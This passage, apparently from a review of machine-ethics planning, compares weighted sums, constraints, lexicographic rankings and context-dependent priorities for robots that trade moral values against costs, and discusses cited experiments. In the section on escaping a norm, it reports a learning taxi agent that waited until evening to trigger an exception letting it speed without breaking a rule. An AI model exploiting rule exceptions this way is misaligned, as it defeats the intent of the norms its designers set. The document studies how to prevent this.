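| Duties with a tolerance of 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties with a tolerance of 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Copy cautious drivers | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
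| Also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The price rises when the designer forbids more states and falls when the tolerance increases. Copying cautious drivers has exactly the same price as the stricter set of forbidden states, presumably because both lead to the same driving. The price of avoiding highways and crowded places varies widely between trips, so a designer who checked only the third trip would badly underestimate it.

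These figures don't measure what the limits achieve. The model includes pedestrians but no collisions, so it can't show how many injuries a 20% loss of task value would prevent. Svegliato and colleagues also acknowledge that compliance depends on the quality of the model and the ethical context. For example, a car that respects every limit concerning pedestrian traffic may still hit a deer if the model omits wildlife.

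The user study involved seven experts in planning and robotics who had worked with MDPs but had no experience in ethics. Each had to make the car follow two requirements: it could never speed in heavy traffic, and it could speed in light traffic, or drive at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once on average. The experts did this once by changing the reward and once by defining duties, penalties and a tolerance, in random order. Every policy from the duties was optimal and had exactly one violation on average. Most of the policies from changed rewards were either faster than the requirements allowed or slower than necessary. Defining duties took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for changing rewards.

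This supports the claim that developers find it easier to state a limit than to find a penalty that has the same effect. But seven people is a small sample, and the task suited the method because "at most once on average" is already a tolerance, which the experts could enter almost directly. If the requirement had been to save time in proportion to the danger, a weight on danger would have been more direct.

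### A minimum chance of survival

In the wounded-person case, the hospital could require an action that gives the person at least a 0.9 chance of survival. Carrying the person gives a 0.95 chance and waiting gives only 0.80, so the robot carries the person under both cost assignments. The price of morality is 58 units under cost assignment 1 and 598 under cost assignment 2, but the decision no longer reverses, as it did under the weighted sum with a life valued at 1,000 units.

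With a limit, the robot can also choose a compromise that it would not choose under any weights, such as meeting the ambulance under cost assignment 2. That option gives a 0.86 chance of survival and has the lowest cost of any option that meets a limit of 0.85.

The drawback is that the robot considers only whether an option meets the moral limit, however much the option uses. It would carry the person even if that used 60,000 units. It also gives no credit for doing better than the limit. If one route gave a 0.90 chance of survival for 50 units and another gave 0.99 for 51, the robot would take the worse route to save one unit. The designer can fix the second problem by including survival in the score. With a life valued at 1,000 units, the routes score 850 and 939, so the robot takes the safer one, and the limit still rules out anything below 0.9. But the designer then still needs an exchange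 rate, though only for choices above the limit.

If the limit applies to the policy's average, as it does in a linear program, the robot could carry the person with a probability of two-thirds and wait otherwise. The average chance of survival would be 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.80 = 0.9, which satisfies the limit. Under cost assignment 1, this lottery uses about 41 units of energy on average, compared with 60 for always carrying, so the program selects it instead.

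Fixed weights cannot reproduce this result. They make either waiting or carrying the better choice, except at the exact value of a life where the two tie. Every lottery between them then has the same score too, so the robot has no reason to prefer the lottery that gives 0.9. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows more generally that a class of problems that includes constrained MDPs cannot be formulated with fixed rewards for states and actions.

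Few hospitals would want the lottery, since its only benefit is to save energy, and one person in three gets the worse option for no reason that concerns them. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) excludes random policies from its method, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. That reason is too broad, since a coin toss between two patients with equal claims can be fair.

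Svegliato and colleagues let a designer turn the program's answer into a fixed choice by taking the most frequent action in each state. With a limit of 0.9, the fixed choice is to carry. With a limit of 0.86, the program's answer is to carry with a probability of 0.4 and wait with a probability of 0.6, so the fixed choice is always to wait. This gives a 0.80 chance of survival, which breaks the limit. To prevent this, the designer has to require that each action meets the limit by itself.

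### When no option meets the limit

Now suppose the road is rough and carrying gives only a 0.85 chance of survival, while waiting still gives 0.80. Neither reaches 0.9, so no policy satisfies the moral principle. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable. They advise developers to reconsider the system's moral implications, and perhaps to extend the task model or adjust the ethical context if that seems safe.

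Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, regard this possibility as a benefit, because it gives developers a reason to stop and ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution at all. They extended the method to principles that consider how the robot's actions affect particular other agents. Their example is a car with right of way where two lanes merge. It can let another car in or continue, and every car loses 1 for each time step before it gets through. They tested three principles:

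- Golden Rule: an action must not lower any other car's expected value by more than the tolerance.
- Act utilitarianism: the total expected value for the other cars must be within the tolerance of the highest total available.
- Veil of ignorance: the car's own value must be within the tolerance of every other car's value in the same situation, leaving aside certain facts, such as which lane each car is in.

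The table shows which tolerances lead to which behaviour, for policies that do not randomise.

| Principle | No policy | Always let others in | Depends on the situation | Always continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Never | Below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 3.80 and above |
| Golden Rule | Never | Never | Below 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule, with an added risk of accidents | Below 0.50 | Never | Never | 0.50 and above |
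| Veil of ignorance about lanes | Below 1.69 | Never | Never | 1.69 and above |

Without any moral principle, the car always continues. So in the last two rows, the limit either leaves the car with no policy or has no effect on what it does. A developer who found that a tolerance of 0.4 was infeasible and relaxed it to 0.5 would have made the car behave as if it had no moral principle, without noticing. Nashed and colleagues also found that a higher tolerance does not always lower the price of morality, even when the policy changes.

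Act utilitarianism always has a solution, because it compares each action with the best one available, and the best one always passes. The hospital could set the limit for the wounded person in the same way, by requiring a chance of survival within 0.03 of the best available. When carrying gives 0.85 and waiting gives 0.80, the robot has to carry. If carrying gave only 0.81, it could wait and save the energy. But the limit would no longer guarantee any particular level of safety. If the best available chance were 0.1, an action that gave 0.1 would count as moral, and nothing would prompt the robot to report that something had gone badly wrong.

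Stopping to rethink is good advice for a developer, but a robot beside a wounded person has to do something. If it drops the limit and minimises cost, it will wait to save energy, lowering the person's chance of survival by 5 percentage points. Scheutz identified this failure in robots that fall back on ordinary utility when every action is banned.

One alternative is to choose the least bad violation. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* describes a robot that predicts the outcome of each action before choosing. Using model checking, a method that examines every possible run of a program, the researchers proved that the robot never selects an action it predicts will let a human fall into a hole unless it predicts the same for all its other actions. This guarantee is useful, but a yes-or-no prediction cannot distinguish a 0.85 chance of survival from a 0.80 chance. *Landscape of Machine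 Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports a 2016 proposal by Dennis and colleagues that an agent should rank its ethical principles and choose the least unethical plan when every plan violates some of them, but such a ranking needs its own justification.

Kolker and colleagues note that the method of Svegliato and colleagues may find no moral solution, and they propose a measure that always gives an answer. The measure is based on a procedure by the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson, in which people judge a decision by imagining how they would look back on it from each possible outcome. An outcome counts against an action if it violates a moral theory that some outcome of another action would have respected, and if the chosen action was more likely than the other action to violate that theory. Kolker and colleagues call the total probability of such outcomes the action's non-acceptability, and the robot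 picks the action for which it is lowest.

For the wounded person on the rough road, the only principle might be that the person should survive. Waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.20 because, if the person dies, the robot could have taken an action with a lower risk of death. Carrying the person has a non-acceptability of 0 because no other action is less risky. The robot therefore carries the person, even though no option reaches 0.9.

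The answer changes if the robot also has a rule against moving a badly injured person. Carrying the person would certainly break this rule, so the non-acceptability of carrying rises to 1. Waiting would not break it, so its non-acceptability stays at 0.20, and the robot now waits. The measure depends on the probability that the robot will have something to regret, not on how serious that would be, so a certain breach of a minor rule can outweigh a one-in-five risk of death. Kolker and colleagues let stakeholders rank the theories, and a ranking seems necessary in this case.

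### The search-and-rescue experiment

A robot can also combine limits and sums. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares several combinations in a simulated rescue. A user assigns a vehicle one victim to save. On the way, the vehicle may find others it could help, and it may have to choose between a direct route through a hazard zone and a longer one around it. Entering a hazard zone always violates a norm.

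The vehicle could contain one of five agents:

- The amoral agent pursues the assigned victim and ignores both hazards and other victims.
- The utilitarian agent diverts to another victim whenever this raises its utility.
- The deontic agent pursues only the assigned victim and avoids hazard zones.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent diverts to other victims but avoids hazard zones.
- The dutiful agent does the same, but diverts only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time, and makes at most one such diversion per mission.

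The last three agents treat hazard avoidance as a limit. All the agents except the amoral and deontic ones also use this utility function, which is a weighted sum:

U = 100 × victims rescued + 50 × victims on board − 100 × victims dead − hazard exposure − time

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each agent on the same 1,000 random scenarios. Each scenario had a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims, five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells, and a safe haven in one corner. The vehicle had to pick up each victim within 45 time units and could carry two at once. It considered diverting only to victims within five cells. Each move took one time unit, except that in one of the two conditions a move into a hazard cell took six. The table shows how often each agent rescued the assigned victim.

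| Agent | Hazards cost extra time | Hazards cost no extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 0.633 |
| Deontic | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Low, but above utilitarian | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | 0.812 | 0.811 |

The three agents that treated hazard avoidance as a limit never entered a hazard zone. When hazards added no time, the dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.540 victims per mission and the utilitarian-deontic agent 1.361. When hazards did add time, the dutiful agent rescued the most victims of the five agents, and its missions were substantially shorter than those of the utilitarian and utilitarian-deontic agents.

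When hazards caused delays, the deontic agent beat the amoral one because the amoral agent drove through hazards without allowing for the delay. A limit can improve a plan only if the plan is not already the best available. Once the delay was removed, the amoral agent rescued every assigned victim, while the deontic and dutiful agents each failed to rescue about 189 out of 1,000. Entering a hazard zone then had no practical downside, so the norm against it left those victims unrescued without protecting anyone in the simulation. A real hazard might destroy the vehicle or injure the people on board, which would justify considerable caution, but the limit would be the same whether or not the hazard was dangerous.

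Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that the results reveal the limitations of purely utilitarian reasoning, and that maximising immediate utility does not necessarily lead to the best overall performance. The word "immediate" matters because the utilitarian agent only imagines moving to a nearby victim and picking them up, and diverts if the utility at that point is higher than it is now. It does not project any further or compare the diversion with carrying on towards the assigned victim.

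In the paper's illustration, the user assigns the vehicle a victim called John, and on the way it comes across another victim, Sheila. Suppose she is five ordinary moves away. Picking her up adds 50 points for a victim on board and subtracts 5 for time, a gain of 45, so the agent diverts. John then dies because the vehicle reaches him too late. His death subtracts 100 points, but the agent leaves this out of its calculation because it happens after the pick-up. The diversion would still show a gain of 50 − 25 − 4 = 21 if four of the five moves crossed hazard cells, each taking six time units and subtracting one point for exposure.

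Over the whole mission, the dutiful agent's plan scores higher on the same formula, because rescuing John and then a third victim, Max, earns 200 points for rescues, compared with 100 for rescuing Sheila alone. On average, when hazards caused delays, the dutiful agent also rescued more people than the utilitarian agent, took less time and entered no hazards. It therefore did better on three of the things counted in the utilitarian agent's own formula, though the study does not report deaths separately. Adding values and costs cannot explain why the utilitarian agent did worse, because an agent that maximised the same sum over the whole mission would have preferred the dutiful agent's results.

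The dutiful agent does better because it looks beyond the next pick-up to check whether it can still reach the assigned victim before the deadline. The hazard limit does not explain its success either. The utilitarian-deontic agent combines the same limit with the utilitarian agent's short projection, and when hazards added no extra time, it rescued the assigned victim in only 50.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the utilitarian agent.

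However, a longer projection would not make a utilitarian agent keep to its assignment. If the vehicle can save only one of John and Sheila, either choice gives one rescue and one death, so the formula chooses by hazard exposure and time. To keep its commitment to John, the agent would need either an extra value for rescuing him or a limit like the dutiful agent's. The experiment gave the dutiful agent both this commitment and the longer projection, so it cannot show how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, researchers could run a utilitarian agent that projects to the end of the mission, once with an extra value for the assigned victim and once without.

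## Can moral values be ranked above costs and never exchanged for them?

Setting a minimum for the wounded person's chance of survival leaves the robot without an answer when every option falls below it, and doesn't favor options that exceed it. A lexicographic order with the moral values first and cost last avoids both problems. Cost matters only when options tie on every moral value, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only among words with the same first letter.

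### How lexicographic choice works

For a robot that makes a sequence of decisions, the procedure is:

1. Find all the policies that do best on the most important moral value.
2. From these, keep the ones that do best on the second value.
3. Continue down the ranking until every moral value has had its turn.
4. From the policies that remain, choose the one with the lowest cost.

In the wounded-person case, with survival ranked first and energy last, the robot carries the person under both cost assignments, because 0.95 is more than 0.80. It also carries the person on the rough road, where no option meets a limit of 0.9. If two routes both meet the limit, it takes the safer one, even if that uses more energy. No cost can override this ranking, whereas a high enough cost would override even a large weight on survival.

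*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) proves that in its model at least one policy always remains after this procedure, even if the norms conflict. The researchers test the procedure on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell. The merchant must first reach the market before sunset, then stay out of areas where bandits attack, and profit ranks last. Every route to the market crosses a dangerous area. When the only norm is to avoid danger, the merchant circles near home until time runs out. With the deadline ranked first, it crosses one dangerous area but avoids another, even though the path through the second leads to more resources. To train the merchant, the researchers convert the ranking into weights large enough to reproduce it, which took about two and a half hours of computation for this small map.

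The case for such a ranking is that no number of minor wrongs seems to equal a grave one. In *Severity-Sensitive Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Planning*, Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum compare it to document classification, where leaking one document from a higher level is worse than leaking any number from a lower one. If a designer attaches a penalty to every violation, enough minor violations will equal a grave one, which they call an additive fallacy. Their planner, which coordinates teams of agents, deals with violations in order of severity, starting with the most severe. In their harbour example, a drone should not reveal its location, but intercepting an unauthorised boat matters more, so the drone intercepts the boat if nothing else can, even though this reveals its location.

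Defenders of weighted sums dispute that this kind of adding is a fallacy. Leaking a thousand documents of low classification could well do more damage than leaking a single secret one.

### A taxi that puts norms before reward

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds lexicographic choice into an agent that learns from experience. During training, a component called the judge determines whether each action broke a norm. The judge contains a model of each stakeholder, such as a taxi company and the police, and these models supply arguments for and against applying a norm. For a ban on stopping in the road, the company's model supplies the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which would suspend the ban. The police model supplies the argument that a parking space is nearby, which defeats the taxi argument, so the ban applies.

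The agent learns separate estimates of the reward and the violations that each action will lead to. Alcaraz gives the example of a taxi about to pick up a customer in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

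The agent discards the two actions that lead to a violation and picks the better of the other two, which is driving at 50 km/h. If every action led to a violation, it would keep those with the fewest violations. This simple version counts all norms equally, but Alcaraz notes that the designer can give each norm its own estimate and rank them.

Alcaraz rejects penalties within the reward because, if the reward has no upper limit, the agent may always find a reward large enough to justify a violation. That is a good reason when the reward is unlimited, but in most tasks it is limited, and a large enough penalty then gives the same choices as ranking moral values above costs.

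In tests on a 10-by-10 grid, the agent committed no violations and scored 77 after two million training steps. The best possible score without violations was 79. In a variant of the task, it reached the best possible score, again without violations. The tests did not include an agent with penalties, so they show that the method works on a small map but not that it works better than penalties.

### Escaping a norm by creating an exception

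In that variant, the taxi is not penalized for time until it has a passenger. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, and being late can suspend the ban on speeding. The agent learned to wait until evening so that it could drive fast without breaking any norm. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs to get around COVID-19 lockdown restrictions on going out.

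Ranking norms above reward does not prevent this. The ranking stops the agent from violating a norm to gain reward, but the agent still uses reward to choose between policies that have no violations, including those in which it creates the exception itself. Similarly, if a hospital excuses robots with a low battery from carrying patients, a robot that ranks this duty above saving energy could avoid it by putting off recharging.

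To fix this, Alcaraz adds more levels to the ranking. The agent also learns how likely each action is to suspend a norm, and it counts as responsible for a suspension if another available action would have made it less likely. The agent should generally not disregard a norm that it suspended itself, unless it had to suspend it to reach another legitimate goal. Even if something else suspended the norm, the agent should comply with it if it can still reach its goal. Alcaraz tried three rankings on six small test cases.

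| Agent | What it considers, in order | Cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Reward | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | Violations, breaches of norms it suspended itself, reward | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | Violations, breaches of norms it suspended itself, goals reached, breaches of any suspended norm, reward | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but it excuses some breaches if it suspended the norm on the way to another goal | 6 of 6 |

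In one case, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. An agent that considers only reward lingers at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds, while under all three rankings the tram leaves on time. In another case, an obstacle blocks a car's road, which suspends the ban on driving on the pavement, but a longer route is open. Under Lex, the car drives on the pavement because it did not cause the obstruction, whereas under Lex-C and Lex-O it takes the longer route.

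Each case has only a few states and no uncertainty, and the correct answers come from Alcaraz's own definition of norm avoidance. The perfect score therefore shows that Lex-O implements that definition, but people may still reject the definition. For example, the definition lets a household's energy system use an exemption gained by sharing energy with neighbours. Alcaraz suggests Lex-C for anyone who disagrees with this.

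### When a tiny difference decides

Suppose the road is so bad that carrying the wounded person gives a 0.801 chance of survival and waiting gives 0.800. Under cost assignment 2, a robot that ranks survival first must use 600 units of energy instead of 2 to raise the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point. It would do the same for a gain of a millionth. Energy can decide only if the two chances are exactly equal, and estimates with many decimal places almost never are, so in practice the robot ignores energy even though it is in the ranking.

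A strict ranking also lets the first moral value override every moral value below it, however small the gain. If the designer ranks survival first, pain second and energy third, the robot will put a patient through hours of agony to raise the chance of survival from 0.8000 to 0.8001. And if the robot's estimates are typically wrong by two percentage points, a difference of 0.001 is almost no evidence of which option is safer, so the robot may be using the extra energy on the more dangerous one.

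*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz et al., 2026) describes this problem for self-driving cars. If one plan violates the top rule by 3.005 and the next rule by 100, and another violates them by 3.006 and 2, the first plan wins because it is 0.001 better on the top rule, however much worse it is on the second.

Giving moral values absolute priority over costs violates the continuity axiom of expected-utility theory. Suppose one option guarantees a person's survival at a cost of 600 units, and the other is a gamble in which the person either survives at no cost or dies. The gamble is worse if it carries any chance of death and better if it carries none, so no probability makes the two options equally good, although the axiom requires that one exist.

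Halder and colleagues also note that, when values vary continuously, a single score generally cannot represent a lexicographic order. In the classic proof, using 600 units would have to score lower than using 2 at each chance of survival, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different chances of survival could not overlap, because a higher chance always comes first. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as possible chances of survival. There are fewer, because fractions can be numbered one after another, unlike the points on a continuous scale.

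### Absolute priority under risk

Philosophers have debated the same difficulty under the name "lexical priority", the view that one kind of reason outweighs any amount of another. Michael Huemer's plain-language summary, *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, gives the example of deontologists who hold that nobody may intentionally kill an innocent person, even to save the rest of the world.

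Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories that never trade a weightier reason for a lesser one run into trouble when the weightier reason only probably applies. Suppose a delivery robot has an absolute rule against killing people. If the rule forbids any risk of killing, the robot can never leave its charging station, because each trip might carry a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal accident. If the rule forbids only actions that are certain to kill, it almost never applies, because hardly anything is certain. The robot could then take a 99% risk of killing someone to save one unit of energy.

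The natural compromise is a threshold, such as a ban on any action with more than a 1% chance of killing someone. But this rule permits two separate trips that each have a 0.9% chance of killing someone, and forbids a single plan to make both, because the plan's total chance is about 1.8%.

Smith and Jackson (2006) press this objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with the case of a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose. Suppose shooting is permissible only if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%, and that it is 4%. Now add a second skier who threatens ten other people and is also 4% likely to be innocent. It is permissible to shoot either skier, but shooting both carries an almost 8% chance of killing at least one innocent person,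 which is above the 5% limit.

A defender of thresholds can reply, in the spirit of *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), that each person has a separate claim not to be killed, so the threshold should apply to each person's risk and not to the total. This removes the inconsistency, but it also permits a robot to expose 1,000 people to a 0.1% risk of death each, which gives a 63% chance that at least one of them dies.

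The puzzle matters in practice because a robot's designer has to choose the period over which to measure risk. A limit of a 1% chance of killing someone per trip would allow a robot that always takes the full 1% to keep making trips, even though the chance that it has killed someone reaches 99% after about 460 of them. A limit of 1% over the robot's whole working life could force it to stop working halfway through.

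Other defenders of absolute priority have built decision theories that keep weightier and lesser values on separate dimensions and let agents disregard negligible risks. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that ignoring improbable outcomes makes it much harder to decide rationally, partly because the decision depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. For example, a robot that ignores any risk below 0.1% will consider a 1% risk of death if its software lists one cause, but ignore the same risk if the software splits it into 20 causes at 0.05% each.

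Small probabilities cause trouble for consequentialist theories as well as absolute ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that tiny chances of enormous stakes threaten to dominate decisions on consequentialist theories. A robot that ranks safety first has this problem on every errand, but a robot that uses a weighted sum has it only when the stakes are astronomical, because a finite weight on a life counts for less as the probability of death falls.

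### A tolerance for small differences

The usual repair is to treat values as tied if they are close enough. Suppose the robot counts two chances of survival as equal when they differ by no more than 0.05, and then takes the cheaper option. It has three options:

| Option | Chance of survival | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 2 |
| B | 0.84 | 100 |
| C | 0.88 | 300 |

A and B differ by 0.04, so they tie on survival and the robot prefers A, which has the lower cost. B and C also differ by 0.04, so it prefers B. But A and C differ by 0.08, which exceeds the tolerance, so it prefers C. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no option is best.

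If the robot compares the options two at a time and keeps the winner, the result depends on the order. It ends up with C if it starts with A and B, with A if it starts with B and C, and with B if it starts with A and C. A robot that keeps checking its current plan against alternatives could switch between the three forever while the person waits.

Alcaraz's version of the repair avoids this cycle because the software compares every option with the best one and not with each of the others. At each level of the ranking, it finds the best value among the remaining options, subtracts the tolerance (or slack) to get a threshold, and keeps every option at or above that threshold. It ignores the tolerance at the last level. Here the best chance of survival is 0.88, so the threshold is 0.83. B and C remain, and the robot chooses B because it uses less energy.

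The slack also protects against learning errors, such as when estimates of 0.999 and 0.998 differ only because training has not finished. In another of Alcaraz's taxi tests, crossing a small piece of pavement shortened the trip. The strict agent stayed off the pavement, while an agent with a slack of one violation crossed it and earned a higher reward.

The method's drawback is that it does not rank the options in a fixed order. If C is unavailable, the best chance is 0.84, the threshold falls to 0.79, and the robot chooses A. Its choice between A and B therefore depends on whether C is available, even though it chooses C in neither case. Brown's rule that an option is right if it produces 80% of the best available well-being has the same drawback. One can defend this dependence here, since a 0.80 chance of survival is a greater sacrifice when 0.88 is possible than when 0.84 is.

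Alcaraz also suggests setting the slack as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst options, which makes the effect much worse. With a slack of 10%, the gap between A and C is 0.08, so the slack is 0.008 and the robot chooses C. Now suppose the robot can also abandon the person, which gives no chance of survival. The gap grows to 0.88 and the slack to 0.088. A is now within the slack, and the robot chooses it because it has the lowest cost of the options that are. Abandoning the person is never within the slack, yet adding that option lowers the person's chance of survival from 0.88 to 0.80.

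Slack can also add up over a sequence of decisions. Suppose the robot estimates each option as if it will choose perfectly from the next step onwards, and allows itself to lose 0.05 at each step. After four steps, a chance of survival could fall from 0.95 to 0.75, which is worse than if the robot had waited for help. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the slack to the whole policy or track how much the robot has already used.

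A fixed threshold avoids both the cycle and the dependence on other options. In earlier work by Neufeld, as Alcaraz describes it, the software keeps every action that reaches the threshold, or the best action if none does. With a threshold of 0.83, the robot chooses B whether or not C is available. When no action reaches the threshold, tiny differences decide again. Alcaraz objects that the choice of threshold may be somewhat arbitrary. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the choice of slack.

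### Sorting violations into bins

Halder and colleagues instead divide each rule's scale of violation into intervals, or bins, and count plans in the same bin as equal. Two plans are either in the same bin or not, so preferences between plans cannot form a cycle, and the order of any two plans never depends on a third.

The drawback is that the robot's choice depends on where the bins start. In the wounded-person case, suppose each bin is 0.05 wide. If one bin starts at 0.80 and the next at 0.85, A and B share a bin and C is in a higher one, so the robot chooses C. If the bins start at 0.79 and 0.84 instead, B and C share the higher bin and the robot chooses B.

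| Method | Choice from A, B and C | Choice from A and B |
|---|---|---|
| No tolerance | C | B |
| Tolerance of 0.05 between pairs | None | A |
| Slack of 0.05 below the best | B | A |
| Fixed threshold of 0.83 | B | B |
| Bins with edges at 0.80 and 0.85 | C | A |
| Bins with edges at 0.79 and 0.84 | B | B |

Bins also allow the planner to use a single score, because each rule now has only finitely many levels of violation and a large enough weight can reproduce the ranking. In the main example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. The first rule is to avoid collisions, with one level of violation. The second is to make progress, with six levels, and the third is to stay in lane, with three. The score, which the planner minimises, is

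score = 32 × collision level + 4 × progress level + lane level

The lane level can add at most 3, which is less than one level of progress adds. Progress and lane together can add at most 27, which is less than a collision adds. Overtaking and returning to the lane has levels 0, 1 and 1, so it scores 5. A plan that stays in lane but makes little progress has levels 0, 5 and 0, so it scores 20. A plan that collides scores 48.

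The full system has 12 ranked rules. Staying within the car's physical limits and avoiding collisions come first, followed by making way for ambulances, and keeping to the schedule comes last. Halder and colleagues ran the system on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with the step-by-step procedure, which optimises one rule at a time. Using the single score took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the step-by-step procedure. When both methods found a plan, the results were almost equally good, but the step-by-step procedure found no plan in 51.3% of scenarios.

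The failures came from the way the solver searches. It tries random plans, and at each step it had to discard any that did not match the results so far, which often left none. Lexicographic choice itself always leaves at least one plan, because the best plan for the first few rules is still available when the software moves on to the next. The failure rate is still a serious practical problem for a car in traffic.

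On a simpler set of 10,000 random problems, narrower bins brought the results closer to the exact lexicographic order. But narrower bins also bring back that order's sensitivity to tiny differences, so the designer has to decide how large a difference should matter for each rule. The 12-rule system scores collisions only as present or absent. If every plan involves a collision, hitting something at walking pace ties with hitting it at full speed, and the lower-ranked rules determine which plan the car follows. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that designers could add more levels for collisions, but the designers would then have to decide how much worse one crash must be than another before the difference outranks all the lower rules.

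## Should the exchange rate change with the situation?

Designers normally keep the same weights, limits or ranking for everything a robot does. Yet most people would want a robot to watch its energy use when it fetches a cup and to ignore energy when someone is dying. Scheutz has this intuition about the wounded person but notices that it leads to circular reasoning. Energy would have to count for less in a morally serious situation, but moral values were put into the utility function to make that adjustment.

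### A factor on costs

The simplest way to model the intuition is to multiply costs by a factor k that depends on the situation:

score(action) = 1,000 × chance of survival − k × energy

Under cost assignment 2, carrying the person scores 950 − 600k and waiting scores 800 − 2k. The robot carries the person only if k is below 150/598, or about 0.25. With k at 0.2, for example, carrying scores 830 and waiting scores 799.6.

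Within a single decision, changing the factor k has the same effect as changing the value of a life. Dividing both scores by k leaves the choice unchanged and gives survival a weight of 1,000/k and energy a weight of 1. Lowering k from 1 to 0.25 is therefore the same as raising the value of a life from 1,000 units to 4,000, just above the 3,987 needed in the weighted sum.

The cup example does not require a changing factor either. If a life is always worth 10,000 units, the robot carries the wounded person under both cost assignments. It also takes the shortest route to the cup, because nobody's life depends on the route. A changing factor matters only if the designer wants a life to be worth different amounts in different situations, such as 1,000 units on an ordinary errand (k = 1) and 5,000 in an emergency (k = 0.2).

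That difference means the robot saves fewer lives with the same energy. Suppose it passes a wet floor on an ordinary errand. Mopping the floor would use 20 units of energy and prevent a 0.01 chance of a fatal fall, which is worth 10 units at the ordinary rate, so the robot drives past. In an emergency, the same robot uses 598 extra units to raise someone's chance of survival by 0.15. That energy would have been enough to mop 29 such floors, preventing 0.29 deaths on average.

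Changing the factor can also make the robot's plans inconsistent. Suppose the robot has a 0.3 chance of finding a wounded person on today's errand. It can take a folding stretcher, which uses 100 extra units of energy but cuts the energy for carrying someone from 600 units to 100. The table counts the gain in survival compared with waiting.

| Plan | Average energy | Average gain in survival | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 0.2 |
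|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stretcher, wait for help | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.12 |
| No stretcher, carry the person | 180 | 0.045 | −135 | 9 |
| Stretcher, carry the person | 130 | 0.045 | −85 | 19 |

When the robot sets out, k is 1, so it leaves the stretcher behind and plans to wait for help if it finds someone. When it does find someone, k falls to 0.2, and it carries the person without a stretcher. This is the second plan, which scores lower than the third at both values of k because the third gives the same chance of survival for less energy. A robot with k fixed at either value would not have ended up with the second plan.

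The robot could instead predict that it will carry anyone it finds. It would then take the stretcher, because −85 is better than −135. But suppose a detour that uses 50 units avoids the street where the wounded person might be, and somebody else would call for help there. The detour scores −50 when the robot sets out, so the robot takes it and avoids a rescue that it would have rated as worthwhile if it had been there. Alcaraz's taxi exploited its rules in much the same way when it waited until evening so that it could speed.

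### Priority orders that depend on context

A designer can also change the order of priorities instead of the weights. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) gives the example of a car that puts pedestrian safety first in busy urban areas, travel time first on highways and smooth surfaces first in construction zones. Because each order is strict, a car in a construction zone would accept more danger to a pedestrian to avoid any extra uneven road, so designers need to check even orders that seem plausible.

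In their framework, each state belongs to a context, determined by features of the surroundings, and each context has its own lexicographic order of objectives. If a state fits several contexts, the highest-ranked one applies. One of their simulated robots collects chemical samples underwater. When it carries samples near coral, avoiding damage to the coral comes first. In eddy currents, saving the battery comes first and protecting coral comes last. Everywhere else, delivering the samples comes first. The coral context ranks highest, so it applies wherever coral and eddies overlap.

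The planner works in four steps:

1. For each context, find the best policy as if that context covered the whole environment.
2. Combine these policies by giving each state the action that its own context's policy recommends.
3. Check whether the robot can reach its goal from every state.
4. If it can't, recompute some of the policies.

The last two steps are necessary because policies that work separately can form a cycle when combined. Suppose a hospital robot's top priority is to move fast in open areas and to avoid disturbing staff in a narrow corridor. The first policy would send it into the corridor as a shortcut, and the second would send it straight back out, so it would go in and out forever.

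To find such cycles, the planner gives the goal a value of 1 and works backwards, passing a discounted share of that value to every state from which the combined policy can reach the goal. A state whose value stays at 0 has no path to the goal. The planner then recomputes the policies for the lowest-ranked context involved and all contexts below it, keeping the actions in higher-ranked contexts fixed. If some state still has no path to the goal, the planner includes the next context up and tries again. In the hospital, if the corridor context ranks higher, the robot still turns back inside the corridor, but in the open areas it now follows a route around the corridor. Rustagi and colleagues argue that this always removes the cycles if a policy without them exists.

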